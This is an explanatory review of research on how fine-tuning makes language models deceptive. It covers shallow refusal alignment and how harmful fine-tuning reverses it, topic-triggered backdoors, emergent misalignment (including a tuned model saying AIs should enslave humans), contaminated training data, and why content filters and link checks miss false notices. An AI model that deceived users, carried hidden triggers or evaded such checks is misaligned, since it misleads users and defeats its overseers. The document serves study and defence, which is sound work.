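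Link checks compare a link's destination with lists of known malicious sites. In the outage campaign, they missed the shared page because it was on a trusted domain. The download site then showed an automated scanner a harmless page about an unrelated company, while ordinary visitors saw the fake download page. An application could allow links only to a short list of approved sites, but this would make a chatbot that searches the web much less useful and would not stop false assurances that contain no link.

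Labelling every answer as model-written is easy and shows users who wrote it. However, the same label appears on true and false answers, so it doesn't help users tell which are true, and users may soon stop noticing it. Warnings can even backfire. Li, Dai and colleagues found that people who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing reminders or alerts, apparently because they took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected.

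More specific labels might work better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests an interface that flags individual messages and lets users open a flag to read about the manipulative tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. Participants talk to a manipulative chatbot with or without these flags, and the study examines how they respond and whether their beliefs shift. The same design would suit false system messages. Outside an experiment, though, software has to recognise a deceptive message before it can flag it, which is hard for an output classifier.

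These defences also work only if whoever controls the interface is honest. They can protect a company that has unknowingly installed a malicious adapter, along with its visitors. But if the company itself ordered the deception, it can put a false notice in the reserved area too. Users can then protect themselves only by checking a source the company doesn't control, and for many of the company's claims about its own systems, no such source exists.

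## Why can a small amount of training undo a model's honesty?

A language model can write false answers and notices before anyone trains it to deceive. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token of a huge amount of text, including novels, propaganda and arguments in which some of the claims must be wrong. To predict such text well, it has to be able to continue both false and true passages. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) reports signs of this in pretrained models, whose predictions changed when false sentences came earlier in the text.

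After pretraining produces a base model, the developer trains it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which researchers call alignment or safety training. This training changes how likely the model is to use each of its abilities, but it doesn't remove them. Someone who wants a deceptive model therefore has to make it more likely to use an ability it already has, which takes much less training than teaching it a new one.

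The developer's own training doesn't always favour the truth either. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared what a model claimed with the information it had been given, before and after training on human feedback. The association between the two, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The paper interprets this to mean that the model still had the information but its claims depended on it less.

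### Refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens

The best-known explanation of why safety training is so easy to undo concerns refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. At each position in a reply, they measured how much the two versions disagreed about the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

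D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

Here P(x) is the probability that the aligned model gives token x, Q(x) is the base model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero if the two models' probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

Suppose that a reply to a harmful request must begin with either the token "Sorry" or the token "Sure". The aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Using natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Later in the reply, the aligned model might give two possible words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while the base model gives each 0.5. The divergence there is only about 0.02, so safety training has changed the opening much more than the later choice.

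Qi and colleagues gave a base model and its aligned version the same harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The two models' predictions diverged much more at the first few tokens than later on, so once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would. The researchers call this shallow safety alignment.

Refusals are easy to train because nearly all of them start alike. The aligned Llama model opened with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when the researchers started its reply with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to 2.1–16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model could already complete a refusal, so safety training mainly had to supply the opening.

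*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the same pattern from the way training works. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already gives the rest of it a high probability. The later tokens therefore add little to the loss, so training does little to change their probabilities.

Fine-tuning on harmful answers reverses this quickly. The aligned model gives a compliant opening a very low probability, so the loss is highest at the first tokens, and training changes the model's predictions most there. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, the aligned Llama model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% within six training steps. After a full training run the rate was 88.9%, but it was only 4.6% when the researchers strongly penalised changes to the first five tokens. A weak penalty on every token left it at 86.2%. These results are better evidence than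 the divergence alone, because the researchers intervened on the supposed cause and most of the effect disappeared.

Work from 2026 suggests that safety training needn't be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presented the training material in stages and suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a high divergence throughout the reply. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the divergence is spread over a passage in which the model assesses the request before deciding. Each paper reports results for its own method, and a high divergence shows that training changed the model's predictions, but not that it made them safer.

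"Shallow" also describes the model's output better than its internal state. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that activations distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly as the replies went on, even when the model kept writing. Partway through a reply, the researchers inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and the signal was clearest at those tokens.

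### False answers involve no refusal

Qi and colleagues' safety tests all count harmful answers to harmful requests. A question about a product's safety record is not a harmful request, and an honest model answers it. The true and false answers might both begin "The product's last inspection found" and differ only in the next word, so protecting the first few tokens would not protect the word that makes the answer true or false. Very short answers, like those of the tuned trivia models, are an exception because the first token may already contain the false fact.

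A broader version of the explanation could still apply. Training changes a model's predictions most where the target word was improbable, so it should change them more at the false word than at the ordinary words around it. The important change would again affect only a few tokens, but they could be anywhere in the reply. Researchers could test this by measuring the KL divergence between a deceptive model and the model before fine-tuning at each token of the false answers.

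### How a model learns to be wrong about one topic

The explanation also has to account for models that answer falsely on one subject and correctly on others. A simplified formula for the probability of a false answer shows what such a model has to learn:

P(false) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here t is 1 if the question is about the chosen topic and 0 if it isn't. The general tendency to answer falsely is set by a, and b sets how much the topic adds to it. With a = −4 and b = 5, the model answers falsely about 2% of the time on other topics and 73% of the time on the chosen one. Raising a alone would make false answers more likely on every topic, which would increase the loss on any truthful examples in the training data. Raising b lowers the loss on the false examples without changing the loss on the truthful ones.

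A real model has no single number b, but its activations already carry information about the topic, because predicting text requires it. Training only has to connect that information to a different kind of answer. The model can then apply the rule to questions it never saw in training, as the trivia models did.

Li and colleagues observed similar conditional behaviour in three small models. The models showed the trained behaviour in 64% to 72% of answers on the chosen topic and in at most 1.5% on similar topics. They learned when to change their answers more reliably than how to change them. One of the behaviours was meant to be a negative slant, but the models learned a positive one, possibly because the model that wrote the training examples had given them the wrong tone.

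A model trained to misbehave after a trigger can also misbehave without it, which makes the backdoor much easier to find. Li and colleagues trained five tool-using models to run a malicious command after a particular phrase. With one training set-up, four of them also ran it in 70% to 100% of ordinary requests.

If the rule does stay within its topic, it will barely change the model's score on an ordinary accuracy test. For example, suppose a test has 10,000 questions, 100 of them on the chosen topic, and the original model gets 97% right on every topic. After deceptive fine-tuning, the model gets 90 of the 100 topic questions wrong and does as well as before on the rest. It now answers 9,603 + 10 = 9,613 questions correctly, or 96.13%. Its accuracy on the topic has fallen by 87 percentage points, but its overall score has fallen by only 0.87 points.

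Harmless fine-tuning can easily lower a model's score by more than 0.87 points. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless examples using LoRA. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by 0.4 points with 100 examples and by 3.3 points with 5,000. A provider that saw a loss of 0.87 points would therefore have no particular reason to suspect deception. Separate scores for each topic would reveal the problem only if the test had a category for the affected topic.

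### Harmless training data can weaken refusals too

Fine-tuning can also undo safety training when nobody intends it to. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that training on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened safety, though less than training on harmful ones did. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the same problem in models that process sound.

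How much safety a model loses depends heavily on the training method. Guo and colleagues measured the share of harmful requests that models answered before and after harmless fine-tuning:

| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
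| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

The first row needs some caution, because the same training lowered Llama's MMLU score from 68.6% to 55.0%. With that much general damage, the loss of refusals looks less specific. Qwen is the clearer case, because its MMLU score fell by less than 5 points while its rate of harmful answers rose by 56 points.

Li and colleagues found no such loss when they trained two instruction-tuned models with LoRA on 5,000 harmless examples. The refusal rate rose from 82% to 95% in Llama 3.2 3B and fell from 100% to 99% in Qwen3 4B. Guo and colleagues trained different models for longer and used a different test, which may explain why their Llama results are worse. But when Li and colleagues tested a deliberate attack that also used only harmless content, the refusal rate fell from 74% to 6% in the Llama model and from 100% to 22% in the Qwen model. Routine customisation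 with LoRA can therefore leave refusals intact, but using only harmless data doesn't guarantee that training is safe.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the cause may again be the opening tokens. Aligned models assign a high probability to a friendly phrase at the start of a helpful reply, but the replies in many harmless datasets go straight to the answer. Training on them therefore makes large changes to how the model starts its replies, which could also disrupt refusals. In one of their harmless tasks, summarising conversations, the rate of harmful answers reached 22.1% after ten training steps and only 25.5% after more than 600. Starting with smaller updates prevented most of the loss of safety. This fits their hypothesis, but it would also fit any other explanation in which large early updates weaken refusals.

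*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) instead attributes the loss to a conflict between the weight changes that improve the new task and those that preserve safety. Guo and colleagues tested this by training on the harmless examples that conflicted least with safety. Llama 3.1 8B still gave harmful answers 52.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. Conflict seems to make the damage worse, but it can't be the whole cause. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other possible causes, including that safety depends on a small share of the weights and that models tend to revert to pretrained behaviour.

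Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harm in place but changes how the last layers turn it into an answer. They found that the signal for refusal still rose through the network after fine-tuning, but the signal for compliance became stronger than it. Copying the final layer's activations from the aligned model restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because those activations almost completely determine the next token, so copying them should restore refusal under nearly any explanation. Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful answers back to 0%, which is stronger evidence because it would be surprising if the model had to relearn from nothing how to recognise harm.

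None of these experiments shows that harmless training makes a model deceptive, since they measure only refusals and general knowledge.

### Directions for refusal and truth

Some researchers look for an explanation in the model's activations. They average the activations for one kind of input, subtract the average for another, and treat the difference as a direction that represents the contrast. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) did this for harmful and harmless requests. Removing the direction from a chat model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones. If refusal depends so heavily on one direction, a small change to the weights could plausibly switch it off.

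Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unclear requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities, and found distinct directions for them. Steering along any of these directions had similar effects, which the paper explains by a shared core with additional features for each category. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites other work that found families of directions that can control refusal.

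Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that three open-weight chat models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. When they asked the models whether harmless requests could cause harm, pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction tended to leave it at no. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests hardly changed the internal harmfulness signal. This supports the view that a little training can change how a model responds to something without changing how the model represents it.

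Whether the same is true of honesty depends partly on whether models have a comparable direction for truth. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found a consistent truth direction in only some models, and the evidence was stronger in more capable ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* tested whether such a direction affects answers by shifting activations from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones. This tended to make the correct answer more likely, even after misleading text.

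A model can also represent the truth but fail to use it when answering. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes perfectly separated true from false negated statements in two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, but both models called nearly every statement false. OLMo 2's answers were only weakly related to the truth, and Apertus's tended to be inversely related to it. Supervised fine-tuning corrected the answers, and the probes did as well as before. This training strengthened the link between what the models represented and what they answered, but deceptive fine-tuning might weaken or reverse it.

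Two experiments with false facts give conflicting evidence about whether this happens. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept statements in a marked part of the prompt. An internal measure of falsity fell from 1.46 in the original model to almost zero in the trained ones, which suggests that they no longer represented the statements as false. When users pushed back, the trained models also maintained the false fact in 47% to 55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original. But the researchers had fitted the measure to the original model, and they acknowledge that training may have moved the signal to where the measure couldn't detect it.

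*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen 3.6 27B to assert false facts, then measured how strongly the true version still outranked the false one internally. Every tuned model asserted its false fact, but whether the true version remained strong internally or was replaced by the false one varied from fact to fact. If the true version remains, a little corrective training might get the model to state it again, just as ten examples restored refusals. If it has been replaced, the model would have to be taught the fact again. The models that kept the true version also behaved worse on unrelated questions, a form of emergent misalignment.

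## Why does training in one kind of falsehood spread to other behaviour?

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow domain can make it behave badly in domains the training didn't cover. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It can be a problem for an attacker, because users are probably more likely to notice something wrong with a chatbot that also insults them than with one that only misstates a product's safety record.

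### Toxic replies after misleading trivia

Vaugrante and colleagues tested whether models trained to give misleading answers also became offensive. They trained GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on misleading answers to trivia questions, with no toxic text among the examples. They then gave the models 150 prompts in ten categories, including provocative questions and requests for jokes. Google's Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, scored each response from 0 to 1 by how likely a reader was to find it toxic. The mean score rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from 0.20 to 0.32 for Gemini. For comparison, the tuned Gemini scored 0.44 for a response that said men are superior to women, which it wrote when asked to comment on the importance of feminism.

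The means are higher than a typical reply's score because the researchers generated ten replies to each prompt and kept only the most toxic one. For example, if an inoffensive reply scores 0.1 and an offensive one scores 0.6, a model with 2% offensive replies has an average score of 0.11, but its worst of ten replies scores 0.19 on average. With 5% offensive replies, the average is 0.125 and the worst of ten averages 0.30. An increase about as large as Gemini's could therefore come from only three more offensive replies in every hundred. Keeping the worst reply is a sensible way to find rare bad behaviour, and the researchers treated the original models the same way. But the worst of ten also scores higher when a model's replies become more varied, even if their average toxicity stays the same.

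The researchers also scored each prompt and reply together as one text. Trivia training had made the models terse, and a short reply dilutes a provocative prompt less than a long, polite one, so terseness alone may have raised the scores somewhat. The researchers compared the tuned models only with the originals, not with models trained to give correct trivia answers in the same short style. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken safety training, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the falsehoods.

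Vaugrante and colleagues think the models most likely generalised from wrong facts to wrong norms. They didn't test this, and they call for further experiments on how the composition and topic of the training data affect toxicity.

### Insecure code, and who asked for it

Betley and colleagues, who named emergent misalignment in February 2025, had better controls. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on simple coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The tuned model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, saying, for example, that AIs should enslave humans. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of its answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is probably the better guide to the model's general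 behaviour.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the paper he co-wrote, Evans compares the model trained on insecure code with models trained on other data. A model trained on secure code showed no misalignment. A model trained to accept harmful requests showed almost none on the same neutral questions, while the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is therefore different from a loss of refusals.

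In the most informative control, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The model trained on this version showed essentially no misalignment. The flawed code can't have caused the effect by itself, because both models learned to write it.

*Nature* published the paper in January 2026 with a *Peer Review File* that shows how much the referees disagreed about this result. One called it striking evidence that fine-tuning in some sense infers the motives behind an answer. Another thought the mention of a security class might simply have acted as a strong, harmless cue that limited what the model learned, and argued that earlier work on a single refusal direction already made the effect unsurprising. The authors replied that refusals concern harmful requests, whereas their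 model gave harmful answers to harmless ones. That seems right to me about the behaviour, but it doesn't settle what happens inside the model.

The control result has not replicated in every model. Nadaf repeated the control with Qwen2.5 14B and found misaligned answers in 1.8% to 5.2% of cases after training on insecure code, and in 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the same code with an educational purpose, which if anything reverses the original order. The first training step did favour misaligned answers slightly more when the code had no educational purpose, as expected. Either the effect of the request is weak in a model of this size, or the original result depends on something particular to GPT-4o.

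### Dishonesty under pressure

The studies described so far mostly counted hostile or dangerous answers. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used two benchmarks to test whether training on bad code, mathematics or medical advice also makes a model lie when it has a reason to. MASK checks whether a model contradicts its own belief under pressure, as in the honesty test described earlier. DeceptionBench also checks the model's written reasoning, and counts cases where the reasoning agrees with the model's stated belief but the final answer contradicts it.

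Llama 3.1 8B was less honest on MASK's factual questions after training on wrong mathematics or medicine than after training on correct material. Its honesty score was 34.3 rather than 56.9 for mathematics, and 38.0 rather than 55.1 for medicine. On requests for disinformation, training on insecure code lowered the score from 71.2 to 36.8, but training on wrong mathematics raised it.

The results on DeceptionBench were less dramatic. The original model deceived in 26.94% of cases, and the tuned versions did so at these rates:

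| Training domain | Correct answers | Subtly wrong answers | Severely wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 24.67% | 31.61% | 26.79% |
| Mathematics | 24.00% | 24.29% | 31.07% |
| Medicine | 22.16% | 29.38% | 34.46% |

Judging by the percentages, the test had roughly 180 items, so a gap of two or three points is about four or five answers. The medical result is too large to dismiss as a difference of a few answers. After training on the severe code errors, the model scored about the same as before.

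Hu, Wang and colleagues then mixed bad medical answers into ordinary training data, to imitate a company that overlooks some contamination. With 1% bad data, Qwen2.5 7B's honesty score on MASK fell by 25% relative to the original model, and Llama's by 8%. On DeceptionBench, Qwen's deception rate rose from 18.89% with clean data to 22.78% with 2% contamination and 26.26% with 20%. Llama's rate showed no clear increase until bad data reached 30%, and at 50% it was almost back to its clean-data level. The claim that "as little as 1%" of bad data sharply reduces honesty therefore holds only for Qwen on MASK.

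Other work puts the threshold much higher. In the *Peer Review File*, Betley and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which broad misalignment appeared only when bad examples made up 25% of a medical dataset or 75% of a code dataset. Differences in what each group measured may explain part of the gap. A model might become less truthful under pressure with far less bad data than it takes to make it recommend violence.

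In a third experiment, the contamination came from users. Llama 3.1 8B played a therapist, and GPT-4o mini played its clients, who rated its replies. Some clients were "biased", meaning their views could lead them to reward unethical advice. In one scenario, an office worker with a history of alcoholism had a strong urge to start binge drinking again. The researchers trained Llama on the conversations the clients had rated highest.

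With no biased users, the deception rate on DeceptionBench was 27.93%, slightly above the original model's 26.94%. With 10% biased users it was 30.51%. The paper presents this as a noticeable increase, but the two rates fit 50 deceptive answers out of 179 and 54 out of 177, and a difference of four answers could easily be chance. The rate then fell to 28.84% with 20% biased users, and rose to 33.52% with half and 36.52% when all were biased. With a second training method, which also learned from the lowest-rated conversations, the trend was flatter and ended at 32.17%. Feedback from people who want to hear the wrong thing probably does make a model less honest, but this experiment, which involved no real people, is weak evidence that one such user in ten is enough.

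### Which models it affects

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, and compared each with a version trained on secure code. GPT-4o again became misaligned, and the largest change was on deception, where misaligned answers rose by 23.1 percentage points. But only two of the open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did in one. Severity correlated with model size (r = 0.67), mainly because of the models with more than 200 billion weights.

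This result depends on the training data, so it should not reassure people who use small models. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models they trained became misaligned on the same benchmark. Some of the benchmark's questions concern safety and harm, so some of the measured misalignment may be the trained behaviour itself rather than a spread to other behaviour.

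Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, avoided that problem by removing test questions from the domain of the training data. They trained eight open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion weights, on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. For each kind, they expressed the change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

shift = (rate after training − rate before training) ÷ (1 − rate before training)

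If a model deceived in 60% of test cases before training and 77% afterwards, the shift would be 0.17 ÷ 0.40, or about 0.43. Dividing by the largest possible increase matters a lot for deception, because the original models already had deception rates of 46% to 70%.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much it was affected. Ministral 3 14B was the most affected, with an average shift of 0.565, followed by Llama 3.3 70B with 0.306. Qwen3.8 27B barely changed (0.001), and the researchers suspect that their LoRA adapter didn't reach enough of its unusual architecture. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be due to incompetence. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, and Schreiber and Goldstein's work shows that results can change a lot between two runs.

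The two studies are easier to reconcile than they look. Domingues and colleagues tested no model above 70 billion weights, so they can't rule out that very large models are especially susceptible to insecure code. But their results show that we can't generally assume small models are safe. Deception was the behaviour that rose most consistently. Gemma 4 31B had an average shift of only 0.079, but its shift for deception was 0.425.

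### A persona, a shared direction or an inference?

According to Nature Asia's summary of the *Nature* paper, it remains unclear how the behaviour spreads across tasks. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which overlap but make different predictions.

One explanation is that the model adopts a persona. Pretraining teaches it to write like many kinds of characters, including villains, cynics and swindlers. Fine-tuning on bad examples would then strengthen one of these characters, along with its other habits. If so, the features behind that character should exist before fine-tuning, and amplifying them in a model that hasn't been fine-tuned should make it misbehave.

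Wang and colleagues found such features in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's activations into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable kinds of text. The *Peer Review File* lists the five features with the strongest influence on misalignment. One was a toxic persona, and the others involved sarcasm, satire or examples of what not to do. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models, where training also amplified features for deception and manipulation. Strengthening a single feature made previously aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting single features in misaligned models brought the rate back to nearly normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found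 recurring stories about villains and domination.

A persona in the everyday sense ought to be fairly consistent, but the tuned models often mix ordinary answers with awful ones. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the theory doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be. Gemma 4's deception rose while its other behaviour hardly changed, which is hard to explain with a single evil character. A merely dishonest character would fit, but the explanation doesn't predict much if we can posit a new character for every pattern of results.

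The inference explanation treats the training examples as evidence about their author. Suppose 1% of programmers are malicious and the rest are careless, and that malicious programmers put a flaw in 80% of their answers and careless ones in 5%. Each flawed answer multiplies the odds of malice by 16, so after three the probability is about 98%. But if the customer asked for flawed code, both kinds of programmer would supply it, so the answers would not be evidence of malice. The explanation therefore predicts Betley and colleagues' result with the security class. It also predicts that a given number of bad examples will do more damage when they come from several domains, because a person who gives bad advice about medicine, money and sport is more likely to be bad in general.

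Another possibility is that many kinds of bad behaviour depend on the same direction in the model's activations, so pushing the model along it for code also pushes it along for everything else. On this account, the model neither adopts a character nor infers anything. Training should then shift the activations similarly for unrelated questions and for the training prompts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found moderate to high overlap between the two shifts. They could also partly predict how misaligned a model's answers would become from its activations before the narrow training, which suggests that some of the structure already existed.

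Nadaf tried to separate these accounts in Qwen2.5 14B. He had the original model process identical text, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a cautious one, and recorded how its activations differed. The differences for four unrelated domains fell largely in the same small set of directions. Blocking those directions during harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the shared directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains also made the model worse. The inference explanation predicts this result, whereas if misalignment were a by-product of training on one task, spreading the data should have diluted it.

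This is the best evidence so far that the spread uses something that exists before fine-tuning. But it comes from one model, and blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the block may have been much broader than the label "persona" suggests. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) also warns that directions computed from good and bad answers may capture differences in style or content. Nadaf kept the text identical to avoid this, and most of the overlap lay outside the directions for style.

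None of this explains why the model doesn't learn only to write bad code. Evans suggests that nothing in the training discourages the wider change, because every example is a bad one. In the earlier formula for false answers, the truthful examples penalised a higher general tendency to answer falsely, but the bad-code training has no such examples.

### What the spread gives a defender

Because the behaviour spreads, a provider can easily check for warning signs by asking a tuned model neutral questions on unrelated subjects. If 20% of its answers are misaligned and each answer is independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten answers will be misaligned. If the rate is 6%, that chance falls to 46% with ten answers but is 95% with 50. Tests of general ability cannot replace these questions, because Qwen2.5 7B scored about as well or better on knowledge, mathematics and coding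 after training on the contaminated data that made it less honest.

The choice of questions matters more than their number. Domingues and colleagues compared Betley and colleagues' eight questions with their own benchmark and found that the questions were good at showing how much a model had changed overall, but accounted for only 28% of the variation in deception. After training on one of the mathematics datasets, the models gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions even though deception had shifted by 0.31. Schreiber and Goldstein found that only 5 of 15 affected cases showed both broad misalignment and a loss of truthfulness. A provider that looks only for hostile or toxic answers would miss many models that have become less truthful.

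Targeted deception will probably leave even fewer of these signs, because its training data include the truthful examples that were missing here. Evans also reports that when Betley and colleagues tied the insecure code to a trigger, the broad misalignment appeared only when the trigger was present. In a chatbot that misleads on one subject, that subject acts as the trigger. Stopping training early can also avoid some of the spread, since Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had usually learned most of the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned.

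The toxicity result doesn't contradict this, because Vaugrante and colleagues (2025) measured toxicity in models trained on misleading answers to random trivia, not in the topic-selective models. Hostile answers from a tuned model are a good reason to investigate it, but polite answers are very weak evidence that it tells the truth about a particular product.

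## Why do content filters miss false statements?

A content filter scores a text for each kind of harm on a fixed list, and the lists in common use mostly leave out falsehood. Adding falsehood to the list would not solve the problem. Wording largely determines whether a text is insulting or sexual, but a false answer can have exactly the same tone and form as a true one, because truth depends on facts outside the text.

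### What a filter computes

OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a free service that developers can call on text and images. According to OpenAI, its model returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories. The score represents the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category. A developer who sets a threshold for each category then has a simple rule:

flag text x if sᵢ(x) ≥ tᵢ for at least one category i

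Here sᵢ(x) is the text's score in category i, and tᵢ is the threshold for that category. The only input is the text. A large classifier may well have learned facts that bear on whether the text is true, but scoring the text doesn't require them if every category concerns things like threats or sexual content.

Filters are imperfect even at the tasks they were built for. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* gives the area under the precision–recall curve for each category. This number summarises, across all thresholds, what share of the filter's alarms are correct and what share of the harmful texts it finds. A perfect filter would score 1. The moderation model scores 0.950 for sexual content but 0.637 for threatening harassment. OpenAI advises developers not to block text automatically based on the filter's output, because it can flag even a refusal that discusses something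 harmful.

Llama Guard 4 is a language model that works as a policy classifier, which means it compares a text with written definitions of forbidden content. It writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories the text violates. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* reports that in the company's own tests, the classifier detected 69% of violating English outputs, with a false positive rate of 11%. In seven other languages, it detected 43%, with a false positive rate of 3%.

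### Which falsehoods the categories cover

Of these four sets of published categories, only Llama Guard 4's mention any kind of falsehood:

| System | What it looks for | Falsehoods that its definitions mention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 13 categories of harassment, hate, illicit advice, self-harm, sexual content and violence | None |
| OpenAI's test of fine-tuned models | 13 categories, including hate, violence, propaganda and advice that breaks its policies | None |
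| Microsoft's content safety evaluators | Violence, sexual content, self-harm and hate | None |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14 categories, from violent crime to abuse of code interpreters | Defamation, false information about voting, and claims that dangerous things are safe |

Llama Guard's three exceptions are narrow. The defamation category covers only statements that are verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation, so it excludes lies about companies and historical figures. The elections category covers factual errors about how, when and where people vote, but not errors about a candidate's record. The third exception falls under "specialized advice", which also includes financial, medical and legal advice. The definition doesn't mention the accuracy of such advice, so it covers both correct and dangerous recommendations about doses.

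The chatbot that misstates a product's safety record could fall under this last category, because it might describe a dangerous object as safe. But the classifier could catch the false answer only if it had information showing that the product is dangerous. Without that information, the answer looks like any reassuring answer about a safe product.

Content filters are also poorly suited to catching false system messages. Llama Guard's definition of non-violent crime includes fraud and scams, so the filter might flag a request for the user's password. It probably wouldn't flag a false outage notice, because the same words are harmless when the service really is down.

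Meta acknowledges that its defamation, intellectual property and elections categories may require up-to-date facts, and recommends more complex systems where these categories matter a lot. The 69% detection rate is an average over 13 categories, so it doesn't show how well the classifier does on those three. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* explains that developers can also rewrite the category descriptions, so a developer could add one that forbids false statements about medicines. But the description wouldn't give the classifier the facts it needs to identify those statements.

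### One wrong date and three kinds of check

Suppose a chatbot writes that the Eiffel Tower opened to the public in 1899. The right year is 1889.

A toxicity filter estimates how likely a reader is to find a sentence insulting or threatening. If a model gets one digit of a date wrong, the correct and incorrect sentences would both score close to zero. Lowering the threshold can't help, because any threshold low enough to flag the wrong date would also flag the right one.

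If a sentence gives the wrong opening date for a tower, none of the 14 definitions used by a policy classifier such as Llama Guard would apply, since the opening is neither a crime nor an election. The definition that covers elections would apply to a wrong election date, but the classifier would need to know the right date, which the authorities might have set after its training ended.

A fact-checker first isolates the claim that the tower opened to the public in the stated year, then searches for evidence and compares the two. Almost any encyclopedia would give 1889, so the checker would mark the sentence as false. Even in this easy case, a careless checker could confuse the tower's completion in March 1889 with its public opening in May and reject a correct answer that gave the month.

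The fact-checker succeeds because it uses information from outside the text. It is also the only one of the three that can fail because it can't find a source.

### What providers check

OpenAI has been closing its fine-tuning platform in stages. Since 2 July 2026, customers who hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days have been unable to start new fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* lists GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano as the models that remaining customers can train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. OpenAI is scheduled to shut down tuned versions of several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, on 23 October 2026. Any deceptive model built on one of these will then stop working, even if nobody has detected it.

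Microsoft, by contrast, has been expanding its fine-tuning service. In April 2026, it announced that its Foundry customers could run reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI's o4-mini from at least 13 Azure regions at lower prices, and it added three GPT-4.1 models as graders (Microsoft, 2026). Google and Thinking Machines also offer fine-tuning still.

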